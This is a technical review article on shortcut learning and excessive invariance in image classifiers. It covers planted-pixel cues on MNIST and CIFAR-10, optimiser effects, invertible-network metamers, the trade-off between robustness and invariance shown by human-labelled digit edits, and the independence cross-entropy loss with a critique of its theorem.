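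The measurement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a shorter distance could be a result of fast learning rather than its cause. Networks trained with the pixel reached 90% much sooner, so they had less time to move.

Another of their results fits the explanation poorly. They trained ResNet-18 first on ordinary CIFAR-10 and then on photographs with the pixel, and the network ended up failing on ordinary photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs already classified 99.52% of the altered training photographs correctly, so the second stage began almost exactly at a good solution. Malhotra and colleagues found the same with VGG-16. Closeness to the starting weights may help explain what a new network learns, but it doesn't explain why a trained network loses a solution that already works.

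### Back to MNIST with different optimisers

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) uses a pixel cue to compare optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss on each small batch. Muon is a newer optimiser that several developers have adopted for language models because it trains them quickly. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix, splits each update into directions of different strengths, and makes those strengths approximately equal. Features that affect the slope weakly can then be learned as fast as those that affect it strongly.

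The training images were MNIST digits with a pixel of brightness 1, whose position depended on the digit. The network was small, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Dragutinović and colleagues chose the learning rate for each optimiser after trying several, trained for ten epochs (passes through the training set) and measured accuracy every 100 batches on four test sets:

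- **Test** had digits with the matching pixel, as in training.
- **Digit** was the ordinary MNIST test set, without the pixel.
- **Misaligned, label = digit** had each digit with the pixel for the preceding one, so that a 3 carried the pixel for 2. The correct answer was the digit.
- **Misaligned, label = pixel** had the same images, but the correct answer was the class of the pixel.

When the pixel and the digit indicate different classes, a network can't predict both, so its accuracies on the two add up to at most 100%. Always shifting the pixel by one class avoids the chance matches between cue and digit that occurred in Shen and colleagues' texture experiment.

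With SGD, accuracy on Test and Digit stayed close until Digit accuracy peaked, so the network had learned to classify the digits before it relied much on the pixel. With Muon, the two curves separated earlier. At the end of training, the SGD network classified the misaligned images by the digit more often than by the pixel, while the Muon network did the reverse.

To check whether the preference for the digit was temporary, Dragutinović and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs, and the SGD network's accuracy on the misaligned images levelled off. They also trained a linear classifier on the last hidden layer at different points during training, and it recovered both the digit and the pixel from the misaligned images perfectly. Neither optimiser had caused the network to lose the information about the digit. In the CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, a new last layer recovered only a little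 of the lost accuracy.

When the pixel was dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. As brightness increased, this advantage disappeared and Muon did better. Dragutinović and colleagues explain that SGD learns the stronger feature first, which is the digit when the pixel is dim and the pixel when it is bright. Muon learns both at a similar rate, which puts it at a disadvantage when the pixel is dim and an advantage when it is bright.

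SGD was still ahead at the default brightness of 1, so the reversal happened at a higher brightness. If the images used the common scale from 0 to 1, a pixel above 1 was brighter than any pen stroke. The finding is useful for understanding how networks learn, but an ordinary image file could not contain such a pixel.

The comparison also uses peak accuracy, which requires choosing the best point in training by measuring accuracy on digits without the pixel. Someone who didn't know about the cue couldn't do this, and they would see little sign in the Test set accuracy that the network had begun to rely on the pixel.

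Dragutinović and colleagues also put the pixel in only 95% or 90% of the training images. Peak accuracy on digits without the pixel was almost perfect for SGD, Muon and Adam, another common optimiser. On CIFAR-10, the 90% condition had lowered VGG-16's accuracy by about 20 points. Digits are much easier to learn than photographed objects, and the 6,000 MNIST training images left without the pixel in the 90% condition are probably enough to learn them well. Reporting peak accuracy may also explain part of the difference.

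### Why the two MNIST experiments differ

Both networks that Jacobsen and colleagues trained with the pixel misclassified most digits once it was removed, whereas the 2026 SGD network relied mainly on the digit even when a pixel contradicted it. The experiments used the same digits and a similar cue but differed in several other ways.

| | Jacobsen and colleagues | Dragutinović and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
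| Network | ResNet and invertible network | Small convolutional network |
| Optimiser | Adamax for the invertible network, unreported for the ResNet | SGD, Muon and Adam |
| Pixel brightness | Unreported | 1 by default, then varied |
| Training time | 100 epochs for the invertible network | 10 epochs, with a longer run of 100 |
| Random shifts of the image | Three pixels | None reported |
| Result reported | One error rate per network | Accuracy throughout training and its peak |

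Training time is the least likely explanation, since the SGD network's greater reliance on the digit was stable over 100 epochs. But this evidence comes only from that small network, and a ResNet might behave differently.

The optimiser is a more plausible explanation for some of the invertible network's errors. That network was trained with Adamax, a variant of Adam, and Dragutinović and colleagues found that both Adam and Muon could do worse than SGD with the pixel at its default brightness. The same explanation can't be assumed for the ResNet, because the 2018 paper doesn't give its optimiser.

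Training a small network with SGD does not always prevent the failure, though. Wu and colleagues trained all their convolutional networks with SGD, including LeNet-5, which is also small, and LeNet-5 still fell to 22.19% on photographs. The pixel they found by search was a stronger cue than a random one, and photographed objects are harder to learn than digits. Either difference could have outweighed any benefit from SGD.

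Brightness could explain a large part of the gap, because the 2026 experiment shows that changing brightness alone can alter the result. Researchers often rescale images before training, so a white pixel in 2018 may not have had the same value as one in 2026. If Jacobsen and colleagues' rescaling made the pixel stronger relative to the digit, their networks would have been more likely to rely on it.

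The effect of architecture is untested. Wolff and Wolff also found that a ResNet trained on MNIST relied heavily on the pixel, but no one has trained that network and the small one under the same conditions. A direct test would be to train both networks with SGD and Adamax on identical images, at several brightness levels, and report both final and peak accuracy. Dragutinović and colleagues' individual runs took only minutes on one graphics processor, so the small network's half of this test would need very little compute.

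## Images that change class while the network's output stays the same

In the experiments with added pixels, the researchers could test what a network relied on because they knew which cue to remove. In ordinary photographs, the cues aren't known in advance. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore also looked for excessive invariance more generally, by constructing images that belong to different classes but produce exactly the same network output.

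### Pre-images and the oracle

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. A network computes its output in stages, so Jacobsen and colleagues define three pre-images for a picture *x*:

- The layer pre-image contains every picture that produces the same values as *x* at a chosen layer.
- The logit pre-image contains every picture with the same logits as *x*.
- The decision pre-image contains every picture that gets the same label as *x*.

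Each set contains the one listed before it, because two pictures that produce the same values at one layer produce the same values at every later layer, and equal logits always give the same label. The reverse is not true. For example, logits of 4 and 8 for "3", with all the others at 0, both give the label "3". The paper reverses the last inclusion, putting the decision pre-image inside the logit pre-image, which looks like a misprint.

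A network that turns 784 brightness values into ten logits has to give many different pictures the same logits, so large pre-images are unavoidable. They become a problem when a pre-image contains pictures from different classes. Jacobsen and colleagues call the source of correct labels (usually a person) the oracle and write it as a function *o*.

An invariance-based adversarial example for *x* is a different picture *x′* that satisfies

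*G*(*x′*) = *G*(*x*) and *o*(*x′*) ≠ *o*(*x*),

where *G* stands for a layer, the logits or the decision. The more familiar kind of adversarial example, which the paper calls perturbation-based, changes the network's decision *D* to a wrong one, so *D*(*x′*) ≠ *D*(*x*) and *D*(*x′*) ≠ *o*(*x′*).

The same misclassified picture can count as either kind of error under these definitions, depending on which picture it is compared with. Suppose people read a picture as a 5 and the network labels it "3". If we compare it with a 5 that the network classifies correctly, the true label is the same but the output differs, which is excessive sensitivity. If we compare it with a correctly classified 3, the output is the same but the true label differs, which is excessive invariance.

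This makes the definition too easy to satisfy when *G* is the decision. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker could start with a picture of an 8 and pick any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. Such examples would show only the ordinary test error. Tramèr and colleagues therefore limit how much *x′* may differ from *x*. Jacobsen and colleagues mostly require equal logits instead, so the network's confidence and its ranking of the wrong classes must also stay the same.

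### A network that keeps all the information

Finding the logit pre-image of an ordinary network is hard because many of its layers discard information. The invertible network from the shiftMNIST experiments, which Jacobsen and colleagues call a fully invertible RevNet, discards nothing until the last step.

Its basic component is a coupling block, which splits its input into two parts, *a* and *b*. The block leaves *a* unchanged and replaces *b* with *b* + *t*(*a*), where *t* is a small neural network. For example, if *a* is 3, *b* is 5 and *t*(3) is 4, the output is 3 and 9. Computing *t*(3) again and subtracting it from 9 gives back 5. This works even if *t* isn't invertible, because the output still contains *a*. The network mixes the values between blocks so that every part of the picture eventually changes, and reversing the blocks one at a time recovers the picture.

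The final representation has as many numbers as the input. With *C* classes, the first *C* numbers are the logits, *s*, and the rest are the nuisance variables, *n*. An MNIST image gives 10 logits and 774 nuisance variables. Earlier invertible classifiers used an extra layer to compute the class scores from the whole representation, which mixed the two parts. Without that layer, the decision depends only on *s*, and *n* contains the remaining information.

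Nuisance variables are the numbers that the classifier doesn't use, but they can still be relevant to the task. If they contain the shape of the digit, the classifier is ignoring the core feature.

The design made the network somewhat less accurate on ImageNet. Its highest-scoring class was wrong for 29.50% of pictures. This top-1 error is similar to that of VGG-19 (28.70%) and ResNet-18 (30.43%), but clearly worse than that of ResNet-50 (24.70%).

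To find images with the same logits, Jacobsen and colleagues used a procedure they call metameric sampling:

1. Run picture A through the network and keep its logits, *s*(A).
2. Run picture B through the network and keep its nuisance variables, *n*(B).
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards, which gives the picture *F*⁻¹(*s*(A), *n*(B)).

The result is a logit metamer of A, because it has A's logits but usually looks different. The term "metamer" comes from perception research, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. If the logits determined which digit a picture shows, combining the logits of a 3 with the nuisance variables of a 5 should give a 3, perhaps in the handwriting of the 5.

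### Spheres, digits and photographs

The first test used a synthetic task called adversarial spheres. Each input is a point in 100-dimensional space on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 10. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The point's distance from the centre determines the correct answer, so people aren't needed as the oracle.

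Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network on 500,000 points from two concentric spheres, and it classified all 100,000 validation points correctly. Yet in the plane through the spheres' centre that contained a point and its metamer, they could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output. A second classifier, trained only on the nuisance variables, did not fail there. The nuisance variables therefore contained the missing information, but the comparison favours the second classifier, because metameric sampling keeps the logits fixed and changes the nuisance variables, which are this classifier's only input.

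A simple constructed classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still fail in this way. It computes a point's distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates, and answers "outer" if the result is above 5.5. On the outer sphere, the squares of a point's 100 coordinates add up to 100, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The classifier gets such a point wrong only if the last coordinate is larger than about 8.35 in size, which practically never happens by chance. But changing the last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere to about 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still answers "inner".

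On MNIST and ImageNet, the metamers looked like the images that had supplied the nuisance variables. Combining the logits of a 3 with the nuisance variables of a 5 produced an image of a 5 that the network labelled "3", with every class probability the same as for the original 3. On ImageNet, the object in the photograph changed while all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same.

Ten logits can easily specify which digit an image shows, but they can't describe the whole image, so much of its appearance must come from the 774 nuisance variables. When Jacobsen and colleagues added a loss built on the nuisance variables, swapping those variables changed a digit's style but not its class. The small number of logits therefore doesn't explain why the class changed in the original result.

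A classifier trained on the nuisance variables of the ordinary MNIST network had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% error of the logits. This result is in some ways more convincing than the metamers, because it uses real test images and doesn't require running the network backwards.

### Two weak points in the method

Metamers would be typical of the data only if the logits and the nuisance variables were statistically independent. Jacobsen and colleagues state this condition and call the procedure a heuristic. The condition fails in the ordinary MNIST network because the logits and the nuisance variables each predict the digit almost perfectly, so they nearly always agree in real images. A metamer that pairs the logits of a 3 with the nuisance variables of a 5 therefore has a combination that almost never occurs in the data.

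The metamers are therefore weak evidence of how often the network will fail on ordinary pictures. They are closer to the tests with a misplaced pixel. They still count as adversarial examples if people can recognise the new class. The paper supports the claim that they can with example images rather than a labelling study, and some of its ImageNet metamers have coloured artefacts.

The other weak point is that a network can be invertible in theory but not on a computer, which rounds every number. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) compares the additive blocks described above with affine blocks, which also multiply *b* by a factor that depends on *a*. If that factor is 0.1, reversing the block magnifies any rounding error by 10, and reversing ten such blocks magnifies it by 10 billion. Affine blocks have no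 limit on this magnification that holds for all inputs, but the paper proves that additive blocks do, provided *t* changes at a bounded rate.

Of the two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the additive one had 89.73% test accuracy and could reconstruct its input with a small error. The affine one had an infinite reconstruction error, which could not be detected from its test accuracy of 89.07%.

The spheres network used only additive blocks, but the ImageNet network used affine blocks in its last stage, so errors in the inverse could have affected its metamers. The metamers were coherent pictures, which suggests that the inverse did not fail badly. A more direct check would be to run each metamer forwards through the network and compare its logits with the original ones.

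The instability also means that an invertible network may not keep all the information in practice. The affine CIFAR-10 classifier shrank small changes to the picture in one direction by a factor of about 500 billion, and a change that small may disappear after rounding. Such a network can be almost invariant to such changes in its entire final representation, including the nuisance variables.

### The same failure in ordinary networks

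Neither problem affects methods that work without an inverse. Jacobsen and colleagues applied one to ResNet-152, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. They repeatedly adjusted one image's pixels to reduce the average squared difference between its logits and those of another image. After 3,000 steps, the logits approximately matched, although the images showed different things.

This confirms that such images exist for ordinary networks, but it doesn't show that invariance is the best description of the failure. Suppose the search starts with an image of a dog and ends with one that still looks like the dog but produces the same logits as an image of a goose. This is excessive invariance when compared with the goose, but it is also an ordinary adversarial example, because a small change to the dog image greatly changed the output.

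*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence by examining the images between a starting image and a target. The method starts with a picture of a goose and changes it step by step towards a particular picture of a dog. At each step, it removes the part of the change that would affect the network's confidence in "goose", then makes a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looks like the dog, but the network is still confident that it is a goose.

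The test used about 1,000 ImageNet pictures with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference between the final images and their targets was about 2 brightness steps out of 255. Confidence in the original class averaged 0.99 for the starting pictures and 0.96 along the straight lines from them to the final images. For DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, these confidence averages were 0.85 and 0.94.

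With standard adversarial examples, by contrast, the network was confident in the target class for both the altered image and a real picture of that class, but its confidence usually fell to nearly zero between them. The images that Balasubramanian and colleagues found are therefore not isolated errors. Someone can fade a goose into a dog while the network's confidence in "goose" hardly changes, which is hard to call excessive sensitivity. However, their method holds only one class's confidence steady, a weaker requirement than matching all 1,000 logits.

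### Model metamers and human recognition

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people share a network's invariances. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values as a natural image at a chosen stage of the network. They call the resulting image a model metamer. They accepted it only if its values matched the natural image's much more closely than those of random image pairs match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the natural image.

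People then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, they easily recognised metamers matched at early stages, but recognised those matched at the last stages at close to the chance rate of about 6%. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely more on shape by altering the textures in their training images. Neither cross-entropy training on labelled images nor a preference for texture is therefore the only source of such invariances.

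When Jacobsen and colleagues make a metamer with the nuisance variables of a real 5, it looks like a 5, but a metamer that starts as noise usually has no recognisable class. Such an image doesn't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance-based adversarial example, which requires people to give the new image a different valid label. It still shows that the network's output can stay the same after everything a person would use to recognise the object has gone.

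Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances in addition to those the task requires. Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, and how well other networks recognised a set of metamers was a good predictor of how well people did.

Later work fits this explanation. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found that late-stage metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but metamers matched to several networks at once were easier to recognise. An image matched to several networks can't depend on the peculiarities of just one.

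Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though not as easy as natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* reports that when a network was trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, images that left its internal response unchanged were usually recognisable to other networks trained the same way, but less so to standard networks.

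### Why robustness to small changes can increase invariance

Adversarial training can increase excessive invariance, although these results might suggest that it reduces it. It requires a network to give the same output for every picture within a set distance of a training picture. If a picture of another class lies within that distance, the network has to misclassify it to meet the requirement.

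*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) begins with the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label. Because no change to a picture can alter its output, the classifier is both perfectly robust to perturbations and as invariant as possible.

They then return to the spheres, using radii of 1 and 1.3 and a more accurate classifier. It ignores ten of the 500 input coordinates but is nearly 100% accurate on random test points. An attacker who keeps each point on its own sphere can change the output only for points on the outer sphere, by shrinking the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarging those it ignores. An attacker can change the true class without changing the output only for points on the inner sphere. Testing for just one kind of error would therefore make one of the two classes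 look completely safe.

Their third example is an MNIST classifier that first turns each pixel white if its brightness is above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and black otherwise. This makes it robust to most small changes in brightness. But adding strokes just below the threshold can make a 1 look like a 4 to a person, while the classifier still converts the image to the same black-and-white version as before and gives the same output.

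Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that gives a picture a different true label, and suppose that some larger change leaves the label the same. A 3 might become a 5 when 20 pixels change, for instance, while moving the whole 3 slightly to the left changes many more pixels. The designer now has to choose how large a change the classifier should withstand:

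- With a limit below ε\*, the classifier may still misclassify the shifted 3, because the requirement doesn't cover it.
- With a limit above ε\*, a classifier that meets the requirement must label the 5 as a "3".

A classifier trained with the lower limit could still learn to handle the shifted 3, but robust training doesn't ensure that it will. With the higher limit, a classifier that meets the requirement must make the error.

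A measure of distance would avoid the dilemma if it always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original classification task, because anyone who had it could take one labelled example of each digit and classify any picture by its nearest example.

### Testing the trade-off on people

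To find out how often small changes alter what people see, Tramèr and colleagues automated the kind of edit that turned a 3 into a 5. For each MNIST digit, they searched the training set for a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only the clusters needed to make the new digit convincing. The successful edits changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

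Another version blended the original towards a different digit, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.3 or 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues also edited some pictures by hand. Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and the researchers counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Type of edit | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| About 25 pixels changed | 55% |
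| Each pixel changed by up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% figure is probably slightly too high. The paper reports 55 pictures with a new agreed label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107 rather than 100. The 2019 paper gives 48, 34 and 18 for the same study. The 55 may also include pictures for which the new label got the most votes but less than 70% of them.

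Tramèr and colleagues then compared the classifiers' answers with the new human labels, using only the images whose label had changed after editing. The table below gives the results for the automatic edits. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that turns images black and white and compares them with a model of each digit.

| Classifier | About 25 pixels | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
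|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, total change up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The robust classifiers agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did in every column, but some of the samples are small. Only 21 of the 0.3 edits succeeded, so the ordinary network's 33% is seven pictures. The comparison also depends on which ordinary network is used. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that an undefended classifier agreed with people on 54% of the pictures with about 25 changed pixels and on none of the 0.3 edits. Two of the robust classifiers scored slightly higher than that 54%.

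Two other results strengthen the case for a trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of otherwise similar networks to withstand increasingly large changes, and the larger the changes, the less often the networks' labels matched people's. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tested a small convolutional network before and after adversarial training. Its accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples rose from 0% to 88.9%, while its agreement with people on 100 hand-edited digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. When they included edited digits with human labels in the adversarial training, accuracy was 79.0% and agreement was 71.0%, so the trade-off shrank but remained.

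A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't prevent this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST when each pixel could change by up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits within this limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the true label never changes within the limit.

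A network can learn such a rule and still do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST digits are centred, cleaned up and well separated, so pictures like the edited ones hardly ever appear. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that MNIST contains features that predict the label and are hard to alter with small changes, but don't define the digit. One example is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good indicator of an 8 in MNIST but presumably a poor one in general. This count is also a cue by the definition used for the planted pixel, and robust training can make a network rely on it more.

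### Reconciling the two effects of adversarial training

In Feather and colleagues' study, adversarial training made model metamers more recognisable to people. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, it made classifiers give the same label even when the digit had really changed. The results are compatible because Feather and colleagues matched a network's internal values and allowed any change to the image, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked only at the final label and kept the changes small.

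The size of the changes used in training may matter too. Robust ImageNet networks are often trained with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, or about 0.016, which rarely alter what a photograph shows. The MNIST networks were trained with changes of up to 0.3 or 0.4, which can turn one digit into another. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tramèr and colleagues found some increase in invariance on MNIST even below 0.1. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 trained with changes of 4/255 stayed confident over a larger region around its images than a normally trained one, although the result for DeiT-S was less clear.

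On photographs, adversarial training removed the effect of a planted pixel only when the limit on changes was large enough to erase it. On MNIST, a limit on the change to each pixel would have to be 0.5 to turn a white pixel and its black background the same grey, and changes that large would also hide the digit. If the limit is instead on the number of changed pixels, moving the planted pixel to another class's position takes only two changes, while the edits that turned one digit into another took about 25. A limit of two would therefore be enough to move the planted pixel and would leave nearly every digit readable.

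## Why cross-entropy stops at the cue, and the loss proposed to correct it

Jacobsen and colleagues explain their networks' errors with information theory. The pixel alone is enough to predict the training labels, so a network can bring the cross-entropy loss close to zero without using the digit. They propose a different loss, independence cross-entropy, which is meant to move label information into the logits when they would otherwise leave it out.

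### How much the digit can add

Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty. Its usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and ten equally likely classes have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The mutual information between a label *y* and a feature *x* is the amount by which knowing the feature reduces the uncertainty about the label:

*I*(*y*; *x*) = *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* | *x*),

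where the vertical bar means "given". The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes it as the average number of yes-or-no questions that knowing one variable saves when someone has to specify the other.

In the pixel version of shiftMNIST, the pixel's position determines the class, so it supplies all 3.32 bits of class information. The digit's shape alone supplies at least about 3.27 bits, because an error rate of 0.39% on ordinary MNIST leaves at most about 0.05 bits of uncertainty by Fano's inequality. But once the pixel's position is known, the shape adds no information about the class.

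The average cross-entropy loss equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the logits are known, plus a penalty for predicted probabilities that differ from the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so the logits carry at least *H*(*y*) minus the loss in information about the label. A loss of 0.005 in natural-logarithm units is about 0.007 bits, so the logits carry at least 3.31 of the label's 3.32 bits. A network can reach that loss by using the pixel alone, and using the digit as well could lower the loss by at most 0.007 bits.

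The digit would add more information if the pixel were unreliable. If the pixel indicated the correct class in 90% of pictures and a random wrong class in the rest, knowing its position would leave 0.79 bits of uncertainty about the class, and the digit could remove nearly all of it. Even then, the network might not learn to recognize the digit. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a common pattern in which the loss flattens on the examples that the cue explains, leaving less gradient for learning core features. The model then overfits to the few examples where the cue is wrong.

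Losses that use no labels can stall in the same way. SimCLR trains a network to match two altered views of the same picture. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) put a different watermark in the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph, so that both views of a photograph shared it. The SimCLR loss quickly dropped to zero once the network learned the watermark, which left little training signal for learning about the objects.

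This account explains why a network can stop at one feature, but not which one. Someone who has already read the digit learns almost nothing from the pixel, so by the same argument a network could just as well stop at the digit. When Dragutinović and colleagues made their pixel brighter, networks relied on it more, although a bright pixel carries as much information about the label as a dim one. Wolff and Wolff likewise changed how much their networks relied on the pixel by changing only the variety of the digits.

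*$V_0$* (2026) separates the information in a shortcut from the information that the rest of the input adds, and concludes that gradient descent will learn the shortcut first because it is easier. That may well be true, but it assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn, which mutual information doesn't measure. Mutual information also doesn't separate cues from core features. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in classifiers of encrypted network traffic, notes that high mutual information can come from meaningful patterns or from spurious correlations.

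Limiting how much information a network keeps about the picture doesn't help either. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes one way to do this, the information bottleneck, in which the network is trained to keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the input. In the pixel version, a representation that contains only the class meets both aims, whether the network gets the class from the pixel or from the pen strokes.

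### From the chain rule to a new loss

The invertible network loses no information, so its logits *s* and nuisance variables *n* together reveal as much about the label as the picture does. The chain rule of mutual information divides this total in two ways:

*I*(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *s*) + *I*(*y*; *n* | *s*) = *I*(*y*; *n*) + *I*(*y*; *s* | *n*).

We can measure the total information about the label by counting what the logits provide, then adding whatever the nuisance variables provide once the logits are known. We can also count in the opposite order. Suppose the logits contain only the pixel's position and the nuisance variables contain the digit's shape. On training pictures, either order gives 3.32 + 0 bits. Once the pixel is gone, the logits contain no information about the label, and starting with them gives 0 + 3.32 bits.

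Ordinary training increases only *I*(*y*; *s*). Jacobsen and colleagues point out an indirect route. The total information that *s* and *n* carry about *y* is fixed by the data and can also be written as *I*(*y*; *n*) + *I*(*y*; *s* | *n*), so reducing the first term must increase the second.

To do this, they train a second network, the nuisance classifier, to predict the label from the nuisance variables alone. Independence cross-entropy is then

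*loss = cross-entropy of the logits − cross-entropy of the nuisance classifier*.

Training adjusts the invertible network to minimize this loss and the nuisance classifier to maximize it. The nuisance classifier therefore gets better at finding the label in *n*, while the invertible network learns to classify from *s* and to remove from *n* any label information the nuisance classifier finds.

For example, suppose the logits have a loss of 0.005 and the nuisance classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, for a cross-entropy of 0.105. The combined loss is −0.10. If the network changes its representation so that the nuisance classifier performs at chance, the nuisance classifier's cross-entropy rises to 2.30 and the combined loss falls to −2.30. Changing how the network represents the digit can therefore lower the loss substantially, even when the network's own predictions are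 almost perfect.

This kind of training can go wrong if the nuisance classifier lags behind the network. For instance, the network could swap how it encodes 3s and 5s in *n*, making the nuisance classifier confidently wrong about both. The classifier's cross-entropy could then rise far above 2.30, although *n* would contain as much information as before and a retrained classifier would recover it.

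A nuisance classifier that fails is also weaker evidence than a logit classifier that succeeds, because the cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the mutual information in both cases. Logits that predict the label well must contain information about it, but if the nuisance classifier predicts badly, the nuisance variables may still contain information in a form that this classifier can't use. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a good nuisance classifier, and suggest checking the result by training a more powerful one afterwards or by making metamers.

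The proposed loss also includes a likelihood term, partly to keep training stable. This term treats each nuisance variable as a draw from its own bell curve, with a learned centre and width, and rewards the network when real pictures produce probable values. Squeezing all the values together would also make them more probable, so the term includes a factor (the Jacobian determinant) that measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around each picture and cancels that gain. The term also discourages class information in *n*, because a single bell curve fits poorly if 3s and 5s form separate clusters.

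### What Theorem 6 assumes

Jacobsen and colleagues' main theoretical result, Theorem 6, concerns what happens to the logits when the data shifts. Writing *I* for information on the training distribution and *I*′ for information on the shifted one, it makes three assumptions:

- *Successful training:* the nuisance variables reveal nothing about the label in training, so *I*(*y*; *n*) = 0.
- *No new information:* the shift doesn't make the nuisance variables more informative, so *I*′(*y*; *n*) ≤ *I*(*y*; *n*).
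- *No synergy:* after the shift, knowing the nuisance variables doesn't make the logits more informative, so *I*′(*y*; *s* | *n*) ≤ *I*′(*y*; *s*).

Therefore *I*′(*y*; *s*) = *I*(*y*; *x*), which means the logits on shifted data carry all the label information that the pictures had in training.

The paper thanks Ryota Tomioka for spotting a mistake in its proof. With the assumptions as they now stand, the argument goes as follows:

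1. Successful training and no new information together give *I*′(*y*; *n*) = 0, because mutual information can't be negative.
2. The chain rule on the shifted data then gives *I*′(*y*; *x*) = *I*′(*y*; *s* | *n*).
3. No synergy gives *I*′(*y*; *x*) ≤ *I*′(*y*; *s*).
4. The network computes the logits from the picture, so they can't contain more label information than the picture does. This gives *I*′(*y*; *s*) ≤ *I*′(*y*; *x*), so the two are equal.
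5. If the pictures are as informative after the shift as before, *I*′(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *x*), and the conclusion follows.

None of the three assumptions guarantees the equality in step 5. Suppose the shift shuffles the test labels at random. The pictures carry no information about the labels, so every quantity on the shifted data is zero. The assumptions of no new information and no synergy both hold, since 0 ≤ 0, but the logits carry 0 bits rather than 3.32. The theorem therefore needs equal total information as a further condition.

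The pixel version needs only a small correction. The digit's shape alone supplies at least 3.27 bits of information about the label, so removing the pixel loses at most about 0.05 bits. The textured version also approximately meets the condition if the digits are still legible against the random textures, which is likely but untested. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume equal total information for a similar result in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*.

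### Information in the logits and correct answers

Even with that repair, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will classify shifted pictures correctly. Mutual information measures how well the best possible rule could predict the label from the logits, but the network uses a fixed rule, which is to output the class with the largest logit.

The earlier example network, where the cue adds 8 to a logit and the digit adds only 2, shows the difference. Someone who knew how the network worked could always recover the digit from its logits, so the logits carry all 3.32 bits and satisfy the theorem's conclusion. Yet the network predicts the cue's label whenever the cue and the digit disagree.

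Training a new classifier on the ten logits of shifted pictures would show how much of a network's error comes from the fixed rule that turns logits into a prediction. If the new classifier did much better than the original output, the logits would contain enough information to identify the digit, and the fixed rule would be at fault. If it did no better, the logits probably don't contain that information.

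### A network that satisfies the loss without using the digit

A network can reach the minimum of independence cross-entropy even when its logits depend only on the cue, so the assumptions about the shift matter more than they may seem to.

Suppose one nuisance variable is the digit's class minus the cue's class, modulo 10 (so 3 − 7 gives 6), and the others describe the handwriting. The network can still be invertible, because adding the cue's class to this difference recovers the digit's class. In training, the cue always matches the digit, so the difference is always 0 and the nuisance classifier can learn nothing from it. The logits predict every label perfectly, and the combined loss is −2.30.

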